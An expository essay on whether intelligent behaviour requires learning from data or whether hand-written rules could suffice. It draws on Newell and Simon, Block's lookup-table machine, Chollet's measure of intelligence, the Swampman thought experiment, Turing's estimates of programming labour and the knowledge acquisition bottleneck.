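# Is learning from data necessary for intelligent behaviour, or can hand-written rules suffice?

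## What "learning", "rules" and "necessary" mean in this debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things people would call intelligent, such as playing chess, diagnosing an illness or holding a conversation. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have disagreed about where a machine's knowledge should come from. Some think people can work out what the machine needs to know and write it into the program. Others think the machine has to learn from data, because people cannot state the knowledge, or cannot state enough of it. In this debate, a hand-written rule is an instruction or piece of knowledge that a person put directly into a program.

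A junk-mail filter can be built from hand-written rules or by learning from data. A programmer can write a rule that sends every message offering a free prize to the junk folder. Or the programmer can collect thousands of messages that people have labelled as junk or not, and run a procedure that adjusts the filter until its answers match the labels. A user might never know which kind of filter they had.

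Today's chatbots and AI agents are mostly products of learning. Learning has worked best so far, but that doesn't settle whether it was necessary. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a surprising amount of it comes from people using "learning", "rules" and "necessary" to mean different things.

### Form and origin

The terms "symbolic AI" and "neural networks", often used for the two sides of this dispute, describe the form that knowledge takes inside a machine, not whether a person wrote it or the machine learned it. A symbolic system works on explicit, readable symbols, such as logical statements or if-then rules. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training usually sets.

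The AI researcher Ashok Goel complains about the labels for this reason. In the 2021 column *Looking back, looking ahead*, Goel argues that the symbolic school is really committed to knowledge and its use in reasoning, while the neural network school is committed to learning associations from data with little or no prior knowledge. Goel traces their quarrel to the older one between rationalists and empiricists in philosophy.

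Form and origin can combine in four ways, and researchers have built all four.

| | Written by people | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic** | Expert system for medical diagnosis | Decision tree built from examples |
| **Not symbolic** | Hand-wired walking robot | Language model |

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, usually taken from interviews with specialists. Building one takes at least two people, a specialist and a "knowledge engineer" who tries to discover the rules the specialist uses and puts them in a form the computer accepts.

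A decision tree also consists of readable rules. It is a series of questions, each answer leading to another question or to a classification. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes a program called ID3 that builds such trees from examples, so no person writes the rules. At each step, ID3 picks the question whose answer best separates the examples into their classes, then repeats the process on each resulting group.

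The robot is the least familiar case. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks*, reported on a six-legged machine about 35 centimetres long, run by a network of 57 very simple units. Each unit sits in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. One unit lifts a leg. Another detects that the leg is up and swings it forward. A single balancing unit adds up how far forward all six legs are and nudges them back to compensate, which pushes the body ahead. One more unit triggers the legs in sequence, and the robot walks. Brooks added further units for rough ground, for whiskers and for infrared sensors, never changing the ones already in place, until the robot could follow a slowly walking person. No unit holds a statement about people or about following, and the messages that pass between the units driving the legs make no reference to the task. Brooks designed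 every connection, and the robot learned nothing. (It has no trained weights either, so "not symbolic" is a better name for its row than "neural".)

The fourth case, a language model, is a neural network trained to predict text. Nobody writes its weights.

Whether a system's knowledge is learned or hand-written is also a matter of degree. Goel points out that image-recognition networks owe much of their success to knowledge that engineers built into their design, which lets them recognise an object anywhere in the picture. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, combined trained networks with a tree search, a procedure that tries out possible lines of play. So hardly anyone in this debate defends a machine with nothing hand-written in it, and the open question is whether the hand-written part could suffice without learning.

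### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This well-known claim is not an argument for hand-written rules, though it looks like one. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, combined into larger structures called expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning that the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out.

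Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system showing general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They offered both as empirical claims that could turn out false.

A symbol system, as Newell and Simon define it, does not need a person to write its symbols. Their leading example is the human being, whose knowledge no programmer typed in. They require a symbol system to be able to create and modify any expression, which is what a program would need to learn symbolically. One of the two programs they named as best known for solving problems at an expert level was Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which improved with play. They estimated that a chess master relies on something like 50,000 stored patterns, and did not claim that anyone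 would have to enter these by hand.

Goel notes that neural network researchers who expect to accomplish complex tasks without symbolic representations deny Newell and Simon's hypothesis. This disagreement is about the form of representation rather than learning, because a symbolic system that learned all its rules would still satisfy the hypothesis.

### What counts as learning

Simon returned to the subject in 1983 and doubted the point of giving machines slow, human-style learning, since one computer can copy another's knowledge outright. His definition of learning became the standard one in the field. Doyle (1988), in *On Rationality and Learning*, quotes it as any change in a system that is adaptive, in that it lets the system do the same task, or similar ones, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time".

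The computer scientist Paul Scott thought this definition was both too broad and too narrow. In *Learning*, a conference paper of the same year, Scott observed that a new blade in a razor improves the next shave, yet nobody would call changing the blade learning. Scott also told readers that he was born on a Tuesday. They had now learned something, but it is hard to imagine any task they would do better as a result. One could reply that useless facts don't count, but Scott's answer was that a fact may become useful later. For example, a visitor may notice a town's library and have no use for that knowledge until a stranger asks the way there.

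Samuel's checkers program raises a third difficulty. After it trained against weak opponents, it got better at beating them but worse at beating strong ones. By Simon's definition, it had learned if tested against weak opponents but not if tested against strong ones.

One could object that the blade in the razor example was never part of the system doing the learning. That objection is harder to make when a programmer replaces a bad rule in an expert system with a good one. The system has changed and does better next time, so by Simon's wording it has learned. If that counts, then writing rules by hand is a kind of learning and there is nothing left to argue about.

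Scott closes this gap by defining learning in terms of what causes the change. Learning is "the organization of experience", meaning any process in which a system builds a representation of its past dealings with its environment and can later retrieve and interpret it. In philosophical terms, Scott calls learning the acquisition of synthetic a posteriori knowledge, which is knowledge from experience of how the world happens to be, as opposed to truths of logic. Facts and rules of inference that the designer supplies are also knowledge, but the system did not learn them, so one machine may learn a fact that another is given.

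Doyle objected that definitions like these would count pointless memorising, such as storing the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees. He wanted learning to mean interpreting experience by making *rational* changes of mind, those with the best expected results given what the learner believes and wants. That seems closer to a definition of learning well, and it is stricter than we need for asking whether machines must learn at all. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* offers a more useful refinement, separating systems that only become more efficient from systems whose knowledge changes. For example, a chess program that saves its old calculations to avoid repeating them plays faster, but it knows nothing it could not have worked out before.

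If we keep Scott's emphasis on the cause but drop Simon's requirement of improvement, we can define learning from data as a change in a system that is caused by examples or experience and affects what the system does later. By this definition, Samuel's program learned even when it got worse, while the repaired expert system did not learn.

### When the learning happens, and in whom

Experience can shape a system before it exists as an individual, while its makers are building it, or while it is in use. A typical language model learns while it is being built. Training sets its weights, and the developer then usually keeps them fixed while people use it. So it can be true both that the model has learned from a vast quantity of text and that it does not learn from its users, if we leave aside its use of what a user has typed earlier in the same conversation.

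People disagree about whether evolution counts as learning. Brooks described it as "a very long-term form of learning", which supplies built-in skills that individual animals can then extend. On that view, no animal is competent without learning, because its genes carry its ancestors' experience. On the narrower view, which excludes evolution, an animal that can walk without practice is competent without learning. The definition above fits evolution only if the "system" is the whole lineage, because individual animals don't evolve. Both usages are defensible, but an argument that switches between them is invalid.

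A hand-written program also raises the question of who did the learning. To address it, Scott borrowed a distinction from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In the 1940s, Hebb noticed that brain damage that leaves an adult's vocabulary mostly intact seems to stop an infant from ever acquiring one, and he concluded that "intelligence" has two meanings. Intelligence A is the innate potential to develop, and intelligence B is the level at which a developed brain works. For machines, Scott used A to mean the ability to acquire an intelligent performance and B to mean the performance itself. When a designer works out how to solve a problem and writes the solution into a program, Scott wrote, intelligence A resides in the designer while intelligence B comes from the program. On this account, most early AI research was about artificial intelligence B.

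### Three readings of "necessary"

The claim that learning is necessary might be true by definition. If "intelligent" means having Hebb's intelligence A, a machine that cannot learn is not intelligent, whatever it can do. The AI researcher François Chollet has defended a similar definition, based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Anyone who means intelligence B will not be persuaded, and no experiment can settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about what the machine does.

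The claim might instead be that no unlearned program could produce the behaviour, even in principle. This is very hard to believe, because a trained neural network is a long but finite list of numbers together with a fixed procedure for using them. If a person happened to type in the same numbers, the program would behave identically. Scott made a similar point about knowledge in general, arguing that it must be possible in principle to formalise whatever a machine learns, or the machine could not have learned it.

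Most of the real disagreement is about a practical sense of "necessary", which the same passage also raises. Something possible in principle may still be "inordinately difficult or even impossible" for a human to write down. Nobody is going to type in those numbers by luck, and copying them from a trained network only passes on what that network learned. Scott gave reasons to expect difficulty in much less extreme cases too. Specialists cannot always see how they do what they do, and a chess grandmaster cannot supply a procedure that reproduces their play. Human pupils get round this by doing most of the work themselves, so even a poor teacher usually manages to teach them a good deal.

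Scott also took a second case from Simon, in which learning would be needed in practice because a system is so complex that nobody can modify it directly, even knowing exactly what knowledge it should contain. Large neural networks fit this description well. An engineer who finds a factual error in an expert system can look for the rule responsible, but a language model has no obvious line to correct.

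On this practical reading, whether learning is "necessary" depends on the task and the resources available. Learning may be unnecessary for controlling six legs but necessary for translating a newspaper, and the answer for any one task can change as tools improve or people put in more years of work. Reflecting on the words alone cannot settle the question.

### Where European law draws the line

In the European Union, the distinction between hand-written and learned systems has legal consequences. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system "may" adapt after deployment, so learning during use is optional. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that automatically execute operations based on "rules defined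 solely by natural persons". The Act's prohibitions and its duties for high-risk systems do not apply to programs outside the definition.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count some hand-written programs as AI and exclude some learned ones. Following the recital, the Commission recognises two families of AI technique: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw inferences from knowledge that human experts encoded. Expert systems belong to the second family and so count as AI. (The Commission writes that they "learn from knowledge", a use of the word that Scott would not have accepted.) The guidelines exclude software that follows fixed human-programmed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, such as a database filter or an ordinary spreadsheet. They also exclude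 some learned systems, such as simple predictors that forecast tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

So the Commission's test depends more on whether a system reasons or learns in a sufficiently sophisticated way than on whether a person wrote it, and its examples are hard to reconcile. It lists search among the AI techniques, yet excludes a chess program that searches ahead with the minimax method, which picks the move that leaves the opponent's best reply least harmful. It gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but elsewhere refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft, found no obvious logic behind the examples and judged that the guidelines had magnified the recital's contradictions about human-defined rules.

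The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The classification also matters less than it may seem, since the European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems face no duties under the Act. But the maker of a hand-written program that scores applicants for a public benefit would have good reason to care whether a regulator classed it as an expert system or a large spreadsheet.

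## Could something be intelligent without ever having learned?

Philosophers have mostly approached this question by imagining machines and creatures that nobody could build and asking whether they would be intelligent. The best known is a machine that can hold any conversation because somebody has already written down every possible conversation.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, argues that being able to pass this test, whatever the judge types, does not guarantee intelligence. Block used "intelligent" to mean roughly "having thought or reason", not "cleverer than most".

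Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's remarks all make sense. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, but the machine only matches strings of text. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of anything clever it says, such as a good pun.

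This is about as pure a hand-written system as anyone could describe, but nobody could build it. With 10,000 choices for each word, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible conversations of only 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block himself estimated 10^1500 strings, guessing that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test would use about 100 of them.

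Block pointed out that the programmers need only one good reply to each remark, so they can store a tree in which only the judge's words add branches. If the judge types 50 of the 100 words, the tree has 10^200 branches. Restricting the judge to Basic English, a simplified vocabulary of 850 words, reduces this to about 10^146. Block accepted that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

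But Block thought the machine's size didn't matter. If "intelligent" means "able to reply sensibly to anything", then an unintelligent thing with that ability is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. The machine is not a contradiction, so the definition is wrong. This seems right to me as an argument against the definition, though we can't conclude much from it about machines that people might actually meet.

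Nobody can store all the conversations that Block's method requires, so any real machine that talks well for an hour must be working out replies to remarks that its makers never wrote down. A language model has billions or trillions of weights, which is far too few for that method.

Daniel Dennett put a version of this point to Block in 1978, proposing to call something intelligent if it replies sensibly and does so without an exponential explosion in the computing it needs. Block answered that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, which is what he had argued intelligence depends on. He added that human brains might fail the condition too, if they only postpone the explosion for long enough to get by. Block probably had the better argument, but Dennett's amended definition is more useful for judging an actual machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block,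 rejects even his basic conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence.

Even if Block is right that good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, his argument doesn't show that his machine is unintelligent because it never learned. He said that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and that he wished he could say more. He also wrote that an identical machine that came into being by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

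We can run the same check on learning. If the machine filled its own table by recording an astronomical number of real conversations between people, it would have learned from data, because the examples would change what it did later. But it would still be a lookup table, and we would have no more reason than before to call it intelligent.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet agrees with Block about lookup tables but makes learning central to intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes an engineer who writes a chatbot by specifying an answer to each possible query, and another who solves an IQ test problem and writes the solution as a program. Nobody expects either program to handle anything new. Chollet argues that the only intelligence at work is the engineer's, and that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record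 a proof.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a system's score on each task is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over some range of tasks. "Priors" are the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts. "Experience" is the relevant new information that it receives during training. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share of the solution that remains to be found by someone who already has both the untrained system and the simplest program that performs perfectly on the training cases.

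A hand-coded program scores 0 on this formula, however well it performs. Its author put in the whole solution, so its priors are 1 and, with nothing left to find, the generalisation difficulty is 0.

Large amounts of training data can have the same effect. If the training cases cover everything in the test, the simplest program that handles the training cases also handles the test, and the difficulty is again 0. Chollet's example is a table that stores past situations and treats each new one like the most similar old one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, yet it would never get better at generalising. He says developers can increase a system's skill by adding data, just as they can by adding hand-written knowledge.

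So Chollet's definition does not favour learned systems in general. A program written entirely by hand could score well if it were good at picking up new tasks from a few examples. Chollet calls an engine that writes programs to solve unfamiliar puzzles an "intelligent system".

Something that never acquires a skill scores zero under Chollet's definition, so the definition itself makes learning necessary, as does Hebb's intelligence A. Citing Chollet's definition as proof that intelligence requires learning would be circular. Chollet doesn't do this. He says that many definitions may be valid and that his is a useful one for guiding research, not the "one true" definition.

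He does have a reason for preferring it, though. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and we can infer that they could learn other skills. The inference fails for Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it could do nothing but play chess.

In people, performing well and having learned to do so almost always go together, so we have never had to decide which one "intelligent" refers to. In *On Swampkinds*, Ruth Millikan recalls a William James story about this sort of muddle. James's camping companions argued about whether a man had "gone around" a squirrel. The man had circled the squirrel's tree, but the squirrel kept moving to face him, so he had been north, east, south and west of it but never behind it. The companions agreed on all of this and disagreed only about what "gone around" meant.

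If the dispute over "intelligent" is like that, we should choose the meaning that suits our purposes. Chollet's suits anyone who wants machines to handle situations their makers did not plan for, and he grants that measuring skill alone is fine when we care only about a fixed task. His definition is less convincing as an account of what people ordinarily mean. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), though sympathetic, doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to acquiring skills efficiently. Someone who stopped forming new memories at sixty but still gives shrewd advice would strike few people as unintelligent. Chollet could reply that working out fresh advice is itself a small act of skill acquisition.

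On the other side, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which treats learning efficiency as one of several rival definitions, notes that schools tend to call students "gifted" for learning quickly rather than for knowing a lot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that Chollet's approach could end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

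### Reasons of one's own

The philosopher Fred Dretske's argument in the 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* does not depend on how we define intelligence. Dretske wanted to know how a belief could explain what an animal does when nerve signals and muscles already seem to explain it.

Dretske's answer uses a distinction that Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate with a garage door. On a hot day, a friend's garage door opens by itself. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. We might still ask why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend connected them after finding that opening the door cools the house. This is the structuring cause, which explains why the system is connected as it is.

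Dretske argued that beliefs explain behaviour in the structuring way. Suppose a rat in a box gets food by pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. A state of the rat's brain, C, occurs when the light is on. At first C does not make the rat press the lever. After the rat has pressed it a few times with the light on and eaten the food, C starts to cause pressing. C comes to do this, rather than some other brain state, because C occurs with the light and the food depended on the light. So the fact that C indicates the light helps to explain why the rat now behaves as it does. At that point, Dretske says, C has a genuine meaning and counts as a simple belief.

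The metal strip in a thermostat also has its connections because of what it indicates, but only because an engineer understood what it indicates and wired it accordingly. Similarly, a rule in an expert system is there because a specialist and a programmer had reasons for it. Dretske treats inborn behaviour the same way, since natural selection set up the connection, not anything in the individual's own life. On this view, learning is what gives a system reasons of its own.

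It is hard to determine from the argument what the rat believes. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, points out that C correlates with many things besides the light, including the closing of the switch that turns on the light, the closing of a second switch that connects the lever to the food, and the fact that pressing will now produce Rat Chow. Dretske answers that C represents only what it has the *function* of indicating, but Stich sees no way to tell which of these that is. Lockery and Stich conclude that the account fits what physiologists know about conditioning but is a poor model of human belief.

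These objections mainly challenge the claim that conditioning is *enough* for belief. Someone could accept them and still think that learning is required. To challenge that view, we need a case in which the same inner states exist without the history of learning.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a being that behaves like an intelligent person without ever having learned anything. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson insisted that there was one. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and he did not see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

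Swampman resembles the lucky typist who happens to enter all the weights of a trained network. It has every ability that Davidson gained by learning, though it has learned nothing itself. Many philosophers find it obvious that Swampman thinks, and so use the story as an objection to any theory, including Dretske's, that makes thought depend on history. Block's view also seems to imply that Swampman is intelligent, since he holds that intelligence depends on the kind of internal processing, and Swampman's is exactly like Davidson's.

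Millikan argues that history matters because it gives the parts of a mind their purpose. An organ that focuses light for no purpose is not an eye, she argues, and Swampman's brain has no purpose either, because nothing selected it to do anything. It therefore cannot work correctly or incorrectly, so it cannot have true or false thoughts. Dretske made a similar point with a car that a whirlwind happens to assemble, identical to his own Toyota. If the needle on the Toyota's fuel gauge sticks, the gauge is broken, but the same is not true of the whirlwind car, because nobody meant its needle to show anything.

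However, the history Millikan has in mind is mostly evolutionary. In 1984 she imagined an accidental double of her own and denied it beliefs because it had no evolutionary past, whereas Davidson was concerned with his double's lack of a personal past. Millikan thinks a thought needs both kinds of history to be *about* a particular thing. Someone who accepts only her argument about purpose can conclude that minds need ancestors, but not that they need to learn, unless evolution itself counts as learning.

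The answer may also depend on the ability. Swampman cannot remember Davidson's wedding or recognise his friends, because "remember" and "recognise" imply an earlier encounter. These abilities require learning, or at least past experience, by definition. But Swampman would solve an unfamiliar chess problem with the same move as Davidson, and no brain scan could distinguish their reasons. It is much less clear what he lacks here by having no past.

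In *Get Real* (1994), Dennett grants that some philosophers think Swampmen and "Blockheads" (Block's machines) are logically possible, but denies that this matters. He argues that it would matter only if we wanted an account of the essence of thought, one that held in every conceivable world. "But who believes in real essences of this sort nowadays?" he asks. "Not I." *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* makes the related point that the saying "whatever walks and quacks like a duck is a duck" is sound because, in our world, things that do so without being ducks are so improbable.

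Copies of a trained network are exact duplicates, as Swampman is, but they are not accidental, so a theory like Dretske's could say that they inherit the original's history. Nobody has to deal with a real Swampman, and Dennett's reply is a good one if we are interested in machines that people might build.

### What imagined cases can settle

A single imagined case can refute a claim that one thing guarantees another, as long as people agree about the case. Block's machine works as a counterexample because most people no longer want to call it intelligent once they hear how it works. Swampman is less effective because people disagree about it and their verdicts are unstable. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* notes that if Swampman appeared on a planet whose inhabitants spoke a different kind of language, even people who had been sure it had thoughts would struggle to say what those thoughts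 were. *Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* goes further and argues that the story undermines itself, because Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson.

No case of this kind can show how hard it would be to write an intelligent program by hand. The nearest thing to evidence is the arithmetic about Block's machine, which rules out writing the answers down in advance. People would instead have to write a procedure that produces good answers to remarks they had not foreseen. Whether they can depends on how much the procedure must contain and how much of it they can put into words.

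## Arguments from the cost of writing knowledge down

Turing thought people could write a program that holds a conversation, but he worried about the labour. In the paper that introduced his test, Turing (1950) estimated how long such a program would have to be. He put the brain's storage capacity at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, leaned towards the low end, and thought most of it held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to do well in the test, at least against a blind judge. He reckoned that 10^9 digits was half the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

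Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at his speed for fifty years would produce

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 = 1,095,000,000 digits,

or slightly over 10^9. This leaves no days off and, as Turing said, works only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". With 250 working days a year, the job takes eighty people. Turing thought a faster method was desirable.

The estimate looks less daunting now. A company with 30,000 programmers could do 3,000 years of one person's work in about five weeks. Programmers today also write much more in a day than a thousand binary digits, which is only 125 characters of text. So if the knowledge fitted into 10^9 digits and people knew which digits to write, they could write them by hand.

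It is much less clear that 10^9 digits is enough. A language model with a trillion weights, at eight digits per weight, takes up 8 × 10^12 digits, which Turing's sixty workers would need about 365,000 years to write. A network is probably an inefficient way to store knowledge, so a well-designed program might be far shorter, but nobody knows how much shorter because nobody has written one that does the same things.

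### Teaching a child machine

Turing's faster method was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Programmers would write the mechanism, and teachers would supply the knowledge, with about as much work as educating a human child. The experimenters would probably need to try several child machines and keep the ones that learned well. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be quicker, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix.

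Writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it saves work only if the child program is simple. If a newborn's brain already contains a great deal of structure, the child program might also be hard to write.

Turing wanted his child machine to take orders in a symbolic language as well as learn from rewards and punishments. A teacher limited to rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number of them given. A child taught a poem this way would have to guess the text and be punished for each wrong guess. Turing even considered building in a complete system of logical inference, with definitions and propositions filling most of the machine's storage, so the machine could have contained a lot of hand-written material.

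Turing also used learning to answer an objection from Ada Lovelace. She wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that held for every computer, people would have to know everything a machine was going to do before they could program it. Turing replied that the teacher of a learning machine will often have little idea what is going on inside it.

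Turing had another reply to Lovelace's objection, which did not depend on learning. Machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out what they would do. He thought that people who find this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983) reports a talk in which Herbert Simon made a similar point. Simon agreed that computers literally do only what people program them to do. But someone who writes a program that searches or learns need not know what it will find, or be able to solve the problem unaided. Since people can write a search program entirely by hand, Lovelace's objection doesn't show that machines have to learn.

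John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted to work in the opposite order from Turing, arguing that a program must be able to be told something before it can learn it. He proposed the "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it things, with no more knowledge of its internal structure than they need to instruct a human. Once that worked, they might be able to tell it how to learn from experience. The philosopher Bar-Hillel responded in *Discussion of the Paper* that the proposal belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which a colleague had recently suggested founding.

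McCarthy was right that a machine cannot learn what it cannot store, but it can store things that nobody is able to tell it, such as the weights of a network. Language models also reversed McCarthy's order. They first learned to follow sentences by training on text, and only then could people give them instructions and facts in plain English.

### Simon's case against machine learning

Simon's 1983 doubts about machine learning were also about effort. People learn slowly, while computers can easily copy knowledge from one another, so he asked why we shouldn't program the knowledge in directly.

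Scott replied that this assumes programming takes less work than other ways of getting the knowledge into the first machine. Students do most of the work of learning themselves. They use practice problems to form their own concepts, including some that their teacher could not have put into words. Scott thought that a machine able to do this would need only as much initial knowledge as a class gets, and could learn the rest from experience. Learning might take the machine as long as it takes a person, so he recommended giving it as much expertise as possible at the start.

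Simon's point about copying supports Scott's case. Each human expert must learn separately, but a machine has to learn only once, and then people can make a thousand copies. Scott concluded that copying complements learning but cannot replace it, because only learning creates new knowledge. Developers now combine the two on a large scale, training a model once at great expense and running many copies.

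Simon could have answered that people have already done the learning, so the machine doesn't need to repeat it. That is a good answer for anything people can write down. For example, there is no need to train a network to calculate income tax when the tax authority publishes the rules.

Scott also thought that the part of a system that builds and maintains its knowledge may be harder to design than the part that does the task, in which case learning isn't worthwhile for a simple task. He suggested that learning becomes more worthwhile as a system takes on more kinds of tasks, and that this may be why creatures as versatile as humans rely on it so much.

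Simon's exception for systems too complex to modify by hand matters more now than it did in 1983, because learning tends to produce such systems. To change a large trained network, developers usually have to train it further.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

So the argument between Simon and Scott depends on how much of their knowledge experts can put into words. The people who built expert systems found out by trying. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of these systems, called the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts the "bottleneck problem", which researchers later called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The AI researcher Donald Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, described the method as turning an expert's know-how into "say-how", which programmers then turn into code. Experts were surprisingly confident that they could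 state their rules. Yet nearly ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations, Michie thought that no more than ten systems were earning money.

Michie distinguished a mild version of the problem from a severe one. In the mild version, experts can state the same share of their knowledge however complex the skill, so building a system is slow but possible. In the severe version, the share shrinks as skills become more complex, so written rules fail on the tasks where people most want expert systems. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh ran tests and found that the share shrinks, and surprisingly soon. The laboratory had also developed software that learned rules from examples, which was on sale, so he was not a neutral judge. But Scott, who had no such product to sell, had made the same point about chess grandmasters.

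The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people have but cannot fully state. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is a common example. Michie suggested that someone building a robot cyclist should record what a human cyclist does, because the recording contains the skill that is missing from the cyclist's explanation.

Tacit knowledge might also explain a pattern that Simon noticed. Staples reports that Simon told his audience that automating a college professor or a businessman had proved much easier than automating a bulldozer operator. One of his examples was Caduceus, a program for diagnosing diseases. Its builders took much of its knowledge from medical textbooks, but nobody has written a textbook on how a machine can see a heap of earth.

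Michie got around the bottleneck by copying how experts train apprentices, which is mostly by showing them carefully ordered examples. An expert supplied examples of good decisions, a program such as Quinlan's ID3 found rules that fit them, and the expert then checked the rules and edited them or added more examples. The expert still had to say which features of a case to measure. Michie found that experts did this easily, although they tended to list some features that turned out not to matter. Learning therefore replaced the part that experts did badly, and people still wrote the rest.

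### Dreyfus and Papert

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the problem was much worse than a shortage of labour. A machine betting on a horse race, for example, could consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do better than the average bettor. But occasionally the race depends on something else, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's quarrel with the owner. The list of facts that might matter has no end, so a machine could never check them all before betting, and if it ignored some it would sometimes lose to an intelligent person. Another program could choose which facts are relevant, but it would need its own way of choosing, and so on forever.

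Dreyfus found a similar difficulty in language. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. He argued that a computer, which needs definite data, would have to determine the meaning of every word before it could determine the meaning of any. People avoid this by leaving meanings vague until they need to be precise. He placed ordinary language among the activities that people usually teach by example and follow intuitively, and concluded that no digital computer could perform them.

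In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a scathing reply from MIT, Seymour Papert (1968) answered that people lose bets too. Most bettors don't know about the horse's allergy, he argued, so Dreyfus was asking the machine for superhuman intelligence and then treating its failure as proof that it lacked human intelligence. Papert compared the circle of word meanings to the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither number can be worked out before the other, yet a schoolchild can solve for both (100 and 1). He accused Dreyfus of repeatedly mistaking his own inability to think of a method for proof that none existed.

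Papert accepted that an intelligent machine would have to know a great deal. To make sense of what its camera records, a robot would need to know about shadows, perspective and which objects fall over. He thought this knowledge was finite but perhaps more than one programmer could supply. He saw money and talented people as the main barriers, since some ideas might need a hundred person-years of programming or a memory of a billion bits. Turing also estimated that about a billion bits of memory would be needed. The Cyc project later acted on this economic view by hiring people to write down everyday knowledge.

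Papert was closer than Dreyfus to being right about what is possible. Language models run on digital computers and handle context and ambiguity well, which Dreyfus thought such machines could not do. But the models learned this from examples, as Dreyfus said people do, and not from a hundred person-years of rules. Dreyfus's point about the horse race also holds in a weaker form, because a finite list can still be too long for anyone to write.

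### The long tail

In *Commercial Applications of Massively Parallel Supercomputers for the 90's* (1991), the computer scientist David Waltz gave a more exact reason why lists of rules grow so long. In many fields, the frequency of a kind of case is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common kind turns up about a tenth as often as the most common. This pattern, Zipf's law, was first used to describe word frequencies in text, but Waltz said it also fits diseases, mechanical failures and city sizes. The common kinds are easy to notice and write rules for, and a modest number of rules covers a large share of cases. People then expect two or three times as many rules to cover nearly everything.

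A simple calculation shows why they won't. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of case, each needs one rule, and the builders start with the most common. The share of cases that the first *n* rules cover is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000).

The bottom sum is about 12.09. For 1,000 rules, the top sum is about 7.49, which gives 62%.

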